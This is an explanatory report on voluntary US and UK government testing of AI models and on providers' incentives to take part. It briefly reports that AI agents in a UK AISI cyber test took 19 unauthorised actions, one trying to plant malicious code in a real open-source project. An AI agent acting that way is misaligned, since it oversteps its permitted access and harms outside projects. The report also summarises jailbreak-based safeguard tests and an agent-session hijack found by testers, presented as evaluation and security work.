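# How voluntary government testing of AI models affects foreign and domestic providers

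## What government testing of AI models involves

In government testing, a state body examines a company's AI model for abilities or weaknesses that bear on national security, often before the company releases it. The testers look mainly at hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily a user can get round the model's protections. The United States and Britain run voluntary schemes, in which the government asks to test a model and no law obliges the provider (the company that develops the model and releases or sells it) to agree.

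How much a government request for early access to a model matters depends on the provider. A US company that sells a closed model, which customers can reach only through the company's own servers or those of a licensed host, may earn most of its income from businesses and some from federal agencies. If the government asks for the model a few weeks before launch, the company has reasons to agree that have little to do with the test, such as keeping its federal contracts. A Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter, may earn its money by selling hosted access to commercial customers. Such a company has no US government contract to lose, and it is hard to see what it would gain by handing over a model early.

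Z.ai, a Beijing company with revenue of $105 million in 2025, is fairly close to the second type. It released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and US government testers simply downloaded the model. About a month later, the government published a 21-page study of it, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). By refusing to cooperate, such a company can prevent government testing only before release, when findings could still change what the public gets.

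### The two institutes

In the United States, AI models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now gives it a third name, but most of its published results appeared under the name CAISI. Its mission includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses "adversary" systems, looks for hidden backdoors in them, and guards against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to US technology. A Chinese provider considering submitting a model would be dealing with an office that does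 all of these jobs. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes two weaknesses in CAISI, its lack of permanent legal standing and its unstable leadership.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. It has working arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere, among others. It works with developers to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute needs the company's consent for access to each model. In September 2026 Anthropic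 declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. UK AISI had tested the model's predecessor weeks earlier.

### How a test runs

Testers' access to a model determines most of what they can learn about it. With the least access, they use the public interface, sending prompts to the hosted model as a paying customer would. They learn what an ordinary user can get, but much less about what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. These safeguards usually come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are tendencies to refuse requests that the provider trains into the model's weights. System-level safeguards sit around the model and are often classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous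 ones.

A provider that takes part can switch off its system-level safeguards for testing. For its GLM-5.2 study, CAISI also ran Anthropic and OpenAI models through cloud services for comparison. It had their system-level safeguards disabled when it measured ability and enabled when it measured the safeguards themselves. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), UK AISI asked for a "helpful-only" version of the model (one without the usual training to refuse) and the means to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen tasks). Anthropic has supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with live scores from its classifiers, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious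 accounts.

Inside access of this kind makes testing more efficient but the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) pointed out that real attackers have none of these advantages, so a vulnerability that took a tester a week to find might take an outsider far longer. Such access can also be dangerous. In one UK AISI cyber test, with the provider's safeguards off and internet access on, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human reviewer there rejected it.

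Testers don't need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model once its weights are published. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's hosted service. To check its set-up, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It added no outer layer of safeguards, because a criminal hosting the model would not add one either. It left the model's trained-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI therefore treated its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

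A company can also open a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese provider, launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint testing on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests and based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark.

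That benchmark, ExploitBench, is a fair example of how testers measure hacking ability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Cyber ranges are more lifelike tests, such as the institutes' "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, so finishing it shows little more than that a model can break into small, poorly guarded networks.

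Biological and chemical risks are harder to measure because testers can't safely make a weapon with a model's help to see whether it works, so they rely on proxies. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so a model could appear dangerous by giving detailed but wrong answers. UK AISI also runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies measure the risk more directly, but they are slow, and the institute does not attempt them for every danger.

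To test a model's safeguards, CAISI gives it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unmodified and then wrapped in the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). Refusals depend a good deal on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated bad purpose.

All this takes time that a company with a launch date may not want to give. UK AISI's 2024 plan, which it described as a work in progress, had three tiers:

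- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those turn up something worrying, a second round with some manual attacks takes another one to two weeks.
- Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend long sessions trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, can take several weeks.

To save time the institute writes its methods, and even a draft of its report, before the model arrives.

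The findings go to the provider and to other parts of government. Officials from across the US government may join CAISI's tests, some of which can take place in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Britain, the results inform UK AISI's dealings with national security bodies and foreign counterparts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Only some of the findings are published. Providers want their unreleased models protected, and UK AISI asks for guarantees that providers will not log the test questions.

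After testing, the provider decides whether to repair a fault, add a classifier, limit who may use the model, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned. If a problem is found after a closed model has launched, the company can still act on it because it controls the servers and can change what runs on them. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the company can apply a repair only to its own hosted service and its next release. Pre-release access, meaning government use of a model before the provider offers it to customers or the public, is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. But the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models seem to have the least reason to grant it.

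### Licensing, certification and a company's own tests

Under a licensing system, a provider would need permission to release a model, and a bad test result could block the release. The Trump administration considered licensing in 2026 and then dropped it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order the president signed that June does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

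Certification, an assurance that a product meets some standard, is separate from testing, and neither the methods nor the institutions are ready for it. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system. It had already stated in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it did not aim to designate systems "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions, so a company that advertises its government test as a seal of approval is claiming more than the testers do.

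Companies also test their own models extensively. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards alone. Government testers add independence and sometimes secret knowledge of how attackers work. But because companies already look for faults themselves, a company that repairs one after a government test might have done so without the test.

### Taking part, keeping a promise and changing something

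People often conflate three outcomes when they call a voluntary scheme a success. Participation means submitting a model for testing, whether or not anything changes as a result. Keeping a promise means doing what the company said it would do; Anthropic, for instance, cites testing by both institutes in an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. Behaviour change means a difference in a model, its safeguards or its release that would not have occurred without the scheme. The first two are fairly easy to check, but the third requires a judgement about what the company would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

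Suppose a US provider gives CAISI a closed model three weeks before launch. The testers measure the model's hacking ability and report two jailbreaks. The company's staff had already found the first and scheduled a fix, and they think the second takes too much work for anyone to try. The company releases the model on the planned day with the planned safeguards, so the testing has not changed its behaviour, even though it took part as promised.

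SecureWorld argued that CAISI's credibility would depend on "whether its assessments change what gets released and how", and by that measure the test was a waste. But the government learned what the model can do before the public had it, which is the first of UK AISI's two purposes. An assessor has to decide whether the scheme is meant to change releases or to inform the government. CAISI's tally of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 cannot settle this, because it only counts tests.

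In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, CAISI's testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within one business day. This is probably about as clear an example as there is of testing changing what a provider does, though the account is OpenAI's own. CAISI had received early access, but it did the red-teaming on the released system, so the fix was to a product already on sale.

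Anyone assessing a scheme has five questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. What does the government ask for? A week with a hosted model is a much smaller request than a month with an unprotected one.
2. Which providers will join? A scheme cannot act through testing on a company that never submits a model, though the government may still test that company's published weights.
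3. Which of them depend on the government that is asking? A company with a lot to lose may agree, or change its plans, for reasons unrelated to anything the testers find.
4. What changed? The answer should be something specific, such as a new classifier or a later launch date, with a record of what the company had planned before.
5. What caused the change? In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's explanation: it was testing the model and strengthening its controls. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.2 exactly four weeks earlier. That may be a coincidence, and the dates alone cannot show whether Z.ai would have waited anyway.

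## What the US scheme asks of providers and what it can do with the results

No single US document covers everything a company needs to know about voluntary testing: what to hand over and for how long, which officials will handle it, and what they can do afterwards, including to a company that refuses. Agreements between CAISI and individual companies cover testing in general. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and a framework that his officials finished in August to carry it out, cover models with strong hacking abilities. In September six companies also signed a White House accord about their own internal controls. The accord is easy to confuse with the testing scheme because several companies are in both.

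### From company agreements to a presidential order

In August 2024 CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the May agreements built on earlier voluntary ones, renegotiated to fit the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI was to use classified environments to study versions of the models with reduced or removed safeguards.

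Because CAISI makes a separate agreement with each company, Microsoft may not have accepted the same terms as OpenAI. All five companies are American or have American owners. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Some officials already wanted a broader arrangement that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. The order Trump signed four weeks later comes close to that.

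### Section 3 of the June order, step by step

The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST does not lead. A company that has dealt only with CAISI would therefore face a different part of the government, much closer to intelligence work.

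**Benchmarks.** The officials must develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Classification makes it hard for a provider to predict the result. Under the order, officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the choice is theirs. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses broader wording and describes the benchmarks as something "against which industry may assess their models". A company should probably rely on the order's narrower wording.

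The NSA director decides on designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. Read strictly, it has the director decide where the threshold lies and does not separately name who rules on each model. In practice, whoever sets a secret threshold will largely decide which models are above it. The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so a foreign company could reasonably find the NSA's role more troubling than a measurement agency's.

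A provider can ask the government whether a model under development would count, but the order does not require it to ask and sets no deadline for an answer. A company with a fixed launch date would want to agree on a deadline before handing anything over.

A provider can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the provider plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before general release so that they can strengthen their defences. Elsewhere, the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among its examples of infrastructure operators that should get better cyber tools.

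Under the order, the government gets access before certain infrastructure operators do. Much press coverage wrongly treats the 30 days as a period before public release. For example, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described 30 days of pre-release access for the government and these operators, as if both had access for the same 30 days.

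If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 November and sell it to everyone from 1 December, the government's access could begin on 2 October, 30 days before the partners get it and 60 days before the public launch. If the company cut the partner stage to a week and kept the same launch date, the partners would get the model on 24 November and the government could have it from 25 October. A company can therefore shorten the total lead time without reducing the government's 30 days. Thirty days is a maximum, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order does not specify how to count the days for a company that releases straight to the public.

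The provider and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. The order gives neither side a veto and has no procedure for disagreements. Sharing this choice is a large request, because early access to a strong model is valuable and companies normally decide for themselves which customers get it.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore does not stop a provider from releasing a covered model, whatever the testers find.

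The clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials leaked a provider's model, the provider could not sue under the order and would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on some other law.

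Section 3 has no pass mark, and a bad result does not oblige the provider to repair anything. The government mainly gains early access to the model. Section 2 of the same order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute patches. A month with a model that is very good at finding flaws could help officials fix them in government networks before anyone else has the model.

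A submitted model could also help the NSA attack other countries' networks. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model, but leaves them to be defined in the framework. The public documents do not settle whether officials may use a submitted model for their own operations as well as test it, which is perhaps what a foreign provider would most want to know.

### The August framework

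Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the officials had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. The public therefore knows about the framework largely from what attendees remembered and told reporters, mostly anonymously.

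Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of the framework. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of each person's access. These security measures address providers' worry about theft, since anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have the company's main product.

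Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, because late training can change its abilities and refusals. But testing late leaves less time to act on the findings. UK AISI's plan allowed several weeks for full expert red-teaming, so a provider that submits late may get the most useful findings after its launch date is set. The advice also fits poorly with the order's timetable, which gives the government the model before the trusted partners get it.

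The vague definition affects some companies more than others. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Although the scheme is voluntary, industry executives had told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged after release.

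Reporters described two separate points about open-weight models. The first is the definition of a covered model. If a covered model must be closed-source, open models fall outside the framework, and Axios and the Journal both reported that they do, though the Journal limited this to open models made by US companies. The second is a statement that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released", which covers only models that people can already download. Anyone arguing that an unreleased model is exempt because its developer intends to publish the weights later therefore has to rely on the reported definition.

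Kimi K3 was closed in practice until Moonshot published its weights, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework's definition would treat such a model as closed, open, or closed and then open. The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could probably change the definition without a new order.

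A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that a month later people familiar with the process still could not say how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or what counted as covered. It also reported that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. One source summarized the definition of a covered model roughly as a company knowing when it is making a frontier model.

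### The refusal to publish

The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official who announced the framework's completion said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

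There are ordinary reasons to keep some details secret. A published threshold might help a company tune its model to score just below it, and details of how officials store models could help a thief. Those reasons apply much less to the rules on confidentiality, permitted use and who may take part, which a company needs to know to decide whether to join. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would stay away because they knew too little, and a foreign provider is likely to be in that position. Secrecy also limits outside assessment, because if a covered provider launches a model without a review, outsiders cannot tell whether it refused, got an exemption, or never received a request.

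Even the form of the results is uncertain. The White House did not immediately say which metrics it would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CAISI has published detailed studies of Chinese models, but this does not show that the new scheme will publish anything about American ones.

### The White House Accord

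On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later accounts). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

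- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and check that it does not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

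None of these layers involves handing a model to the government. The company hires the external auditor, who reports to the company's board. A provider could therefore comply fully with the accord while refusing every request from CAISI or the NSA. It could also cooperate with government testing without complying with the accord, because a test of a model's hacking ability reveals little about how attentive the company's board is.

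The accord covers some companies that the August framework may not. Nvidia publishes open models, which the framework reportedly exempts, and Meta might fall outside it too, according to the Journal. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

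The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

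Most of these deadlines are for setting things up. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with quite different standards. An assessor could check in February whether the teams and auditors exist. Learning whether any model had changed would take longer and probably require information from inside the companies.

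### Whether a foreign provider could join

The June order refers to "AI developers" and has no nationality limit, so its wording would allow a foreign company to ask the NSA whether its model is covered. Officials' reported plans are narrower. Rozen described tests of the most advanced US models, and Ramkumar described a framework for makers of closed US models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration built the framework around developers who cooperate voluntarily, and one source thought Chinese companies had no interest in the US goodwill the framework relies on.

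A company can hand over a model without seeing classified information, but its staff might need security clearance to learn where the threshold lies, why their model crossed it, or what the testers found. A provider that cannot read its results could not use them to fix its model, so the test would inform only the US government. Officials could perhaps write an unclassified summary, but neither the order nor reports about the framework show whether they would, or whether a foreign company's employees could get clearance.

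A Canadian company's closed model could fit the reported definition except for its nationality, and the company's main problem would be clearance. The definition would exclude an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai regardless of the developer's nationality. CAISI's agreements may be an easier route for either company, since part of CAISI's job is to lead unclassified tests, but the five companies named in the 2024 and May 2026 announcements all have American owners.

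The table compares the three arrangements and marks what remains unknown.

| | CAISI agreements | June order and August framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request to the provider** | Access to models, including versions with reduced safeguards. *Unknown:* how long before release | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and a joint choice of those partners. *Unknown:* limits on government use | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and board oversight. No government testing |
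| **Who decides** | The provider decides whether to release; CAISI runs the tests | The NSA director sets the threshold; the provider decides whether to submit and release. *Unknown:* who settles disputes over partners | Each company, which also hires its own auditor |
| **What the public can see** | Announcements of the agreements and some test results | The order only. The benchmarks and threshold are classified, and the framework is unpublished. *Unknown:* whether results will appear | The accord and its deadlines. *Unknown:* whether auditors' findings will appear |
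| **What follows refusal** | No known penalty | No penalty in the order, but agencies keep their other powers. *Unknown:* when they would use them | No legal penalty |
| **Could a foreign provider join?** | Possibly, but the five named providers all have US owners. *Unknown:* whether CAISI would agree | The order allows it, but reports describe a scheme for closed US models. *Unknown:* whether foreign staff could get clearance | All six signers are US companies. *Unknown:* whether others may sign |

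## Working out whether a provider will take part

A provider that receives a request for early access to a model has to weigh what it would gain by agreeing against what it would lose. One inequality covers the main considerations. The provider takes part if

**G + R + (q0 − q1)H > D + S + F**

The amounts are in millions of dollars, and each term measures a difference between taking part and staying out.

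- G is the government business that the provider gains by taking part.
- R is the extra revenue from commercial customers who value the test.
- q0 is the chance that the government restricts the provider if it stays out, and q1 is the chance if it takes part. H is the loss that a restriction, such as an export control or a ban on federal purchases, would cause.
- D is the cost of delay, mainly sales lost because the model launches later.
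- S is the cost of staff and security, such as engineers' time and protecting the weights while officials have them.
- F is the expected cost of bad findings, including repairs and lost customers.

It is easy to count the same loss twice. A federal contract the provider would lose by refusing belongs in either G or H, not both. The risk that the findings will provoke a restriction belongs in F, and q1 covers only restrictions that would happen for other reasons.

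### Two invented providers

Provider A is a US company that sells a closed model to businesses and federal agencies. Provider B is a foreign company that publishes its weights and earns its money from commercial customers. All the figures are invented.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| G, government business | 100 | 0 |
| R, commercial revenue | 50 | 3 |
| q0 − q1, fall in the chance of restriction | 0.10 | 0.02 |
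| H, loss from restriction | 2,000 | 100 |
| (q0 − q1)H | 200 | 2 |
| **Total benefits** | **350** | **5** |
| D, delay | 200 | 10 |
| S, staff and security | 10 | 5 |
| F, bad findings | 40 | 3 |
| **Total costs** | **250** | **18** |
| **Decision** | Joins, by 100 | Stays out, by 13 |

More than half of A's benefits come from the threat. Without it, A's benefits would be 150 and its costs 250, so it would not take part. A's decision therefore depends on whether officials treat cooperative companies more gently. A needs a difference of five percentage points to break even, because 0.05 × 2,000 equals its shortfall of 100. B needs a difference of 15 points but expects only two.

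Delay is A's largest cost. Suppose the delay cost, D, of 200 comes from a 30-day wait and builds up evenly. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested that companies might agree to testing two or three weeks before general release. At three weeks, D falls to 140, and joining is still worthwhile for A only because of the threat. At two weeks, D is about 93 and total costs are about 143, so A would join even without the threat, because its other benefits are worth 150. In practice, testing can overlap with a company's launch preparations, so 30 days of government access may cause much less than 30 days of delay.

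A large H is not enough to make a provider join. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the US government will restrict a foreign provider, whether or not the provider submits its models. Then q0 and q1 are both 0.6, and taking part gives the provider no protection, even if a restriction would bankrupt it. The provider has high exposure, meaning that it could lose a lot from the government's actions, but it faces no conditional threat, meaning a penalty that it could avoid or make less likely by taking part. Submitting a model could even make a restriction more likely, so that q0 − q1 is negative, if it drew officials' attention to a company they had not been watching. Anyone who argues that a company will cooperate because it needs the American market therefore has to show both high exposure and a conditional threat.

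### Whether to repair what the testers find

If the testers find a fault, a provider that took part repairs it when the repair costs less than the losses it prevents.

Suppose the testers find a way round A's safeguards and a repair would cost 15. If leaving the fault would raise A's chance of losing 2,000 by five percentage points, the repair prevents an expected loss of 100, so A makes it. Even a rise of 0.75 points would justify the repair. If leaving the fault would cost only 10 in lost sales, A does not repair it. B has only 100 to lose, so a five-point rise is an expected loss of 5, and B would not repair the same fault.

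When a provider estimates F, it should assume that it will later choose the cheaper option. The dangerous fault would therefore cost A 15 (the repair) rather than 100.

A company that refuses testing can make the same calculation about any fault it reads about in a government study of its published weights.

Keeping results secret weakens the commercial reason to make repairs. Customers can't leave over a fault they never hear about, so the 10 in lost sales may be closer to zero. The remaining reasons to make repairs are mainly the government's leverage and the company's own belief that it should.

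### Agreements under threat of something worse

Economists developed the theory behind (q0 − q1)H to explain why polluters sign voluntary agreements. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the working paper behind their 1998 journal article, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator that negotiates with a firm while a law is possible. They found that, with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement sometimes achieves the ideal cut.

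*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models when a firm will sign. In the simplest case, where the firm would otherwise do nothing, it signs if the agreement costs no more than the probability that a law passes times the cost of complying with that law. If a law would cost 200 and has a 25% chance of passing, the firm will accept any agreement that costs up to 50. The regulator accepts less than it would get from the law because the agreement is certain and avoids the expense of legislating.

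This result depends on the regulator promising not to legislate once the firm signs, which makes q1 zero. The June order contains no such promise, and Anthropic came under export controls that month despite its testing agreement with CAISI. One case can't show how much the agreement lowered Anthropic's risk, but the risk was evidently not zero. A provider that assumes joining will protect it completely overestimates the benefit.

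Fleckinger and Glachant point out that a regulator who legislates first and negotiates afterwards removes the firm's reason to sign. By the same logic, a government that has already restricted a foreign provider can't use that restriction as a threat, though it could offer to lift it.

Segerson and Miceli took the probability of a law as given, but companies can influence it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability as the result of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. A provider could likewise lobby to lower q0 instead of submitting its model. Fleckinger and Glachant add that a firm can weaken the threat by cleaning up a little on its own, because the regulator then has less to gain from fighting for a law. The White House Accord might similarly lower q0 if the companies' internal controls reassure officials, which would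 also reduce the benefit of government testing to those companies.

Some voluntary programmes have no strong threat behind them. Lyon argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that governments may offer firms publicity and modest technical help because political opposition has ruled out a tax. The US testing scheme partly fits this description, since the administration considered licensing and dropped it. Ball and Frazier also doubted that the president had legal authority to compel testing. The more credible threat to an AI company is probably a penalty aimed at that company alone, under powers the government already has.

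A government can also promise to treat companies the same whether or not they join. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told companies that its programme on toxic chemicals was "enforcement neutral", meaning that they would get neither special scrutiny for refusing nor relief for joining. If companies believe such a promise, q0 equals q1 and the threat term disappears, which would be enough to reverse Provider A's decision.

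### What customers would pay for

The theory of clubs helps to explain R. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary environmental programme as a club whose main benefit is a good reputation. Members can share the reputation without using it up, and non-members can't claim it. A programme with its own rules and some enforcement is more credible than a company's announcement of its own good behaviour, because the company could quietly change its policy.

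The club works only if someone rewards its members. Potoski and Prakash describe this as a separate problem, because a company can do everything the programme asks and its customers may still not care. Government testing of AI models gives customers little reason to reward a provider. The provider gets no certificate and perhaps no published result, so it can advertise only that officials tested its model, not that the model did well.

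Business customers have reasons to want safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies that build products on an AI system bear some of the costs of its failures, so the provider can charge them more for a safer system. A government test adds to R only if it tells these customers something new about safety. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which are much of what government testers look for. A bank may pay more for a model that won't leak its customers' data, but it gains less from knowing that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

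Open weights make it harder to reserve the reputation for members. If Provider B submitted a model and then published its weights, any cloud company could host the same model and advertise the test. B would bear the cost of testing and share the benefit with its competitors. B would keep more of the benefit if customers credited the developer rather than the model. Potoski and Prakash note that overseas customers may persuade firms in less developed countries to join a programme when their own governments regulate weakly.

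Raising the rewards for taking part tends to raise the burden as well. Coglianese and Nash (2008) found in *Government Clubs* that the EPA programmes with the most valuable benefits had the fewest members. The agency faced political risks when it rewarded companies it was supposed to regulate, so it attached stricter entry conditions to the better rewards. If the US government gave providers contracts in exchange for testing, it might do the same, which would raise S along with G.

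Companies also worry that a programme will become more demanding after they join. Potoski and Prakash suggest that organisers can reassure them by giving members a say in the rules or by requiring a large majority to change them. The public details of the August framework include no such protection. A provider might reasonably count against joining the possibility that a 14-day request this year could become a 30-day request next year, when refusing would be more conspicuous.

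### When silence is bad news

A provider may also join because customers would otherwise assume it had something to hide. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

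Economists call this unravelling. In AI, the provider with the best test result would publish it, the next best would publish to avoid being confused with those that scored lower, and so on down the ranking. Only a provider with the lowest possible score would have no reason to publish.

The argument holds only under several conditions. Grossman assumed that sellers could disclose cheaply and that buyers could check what they said. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer, and stressed that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. If testing is secret, customers can't tell whether a quiet provider is withholding a result or has none to withhold. If the results are classified, a provider that did well may be unable to prove it.

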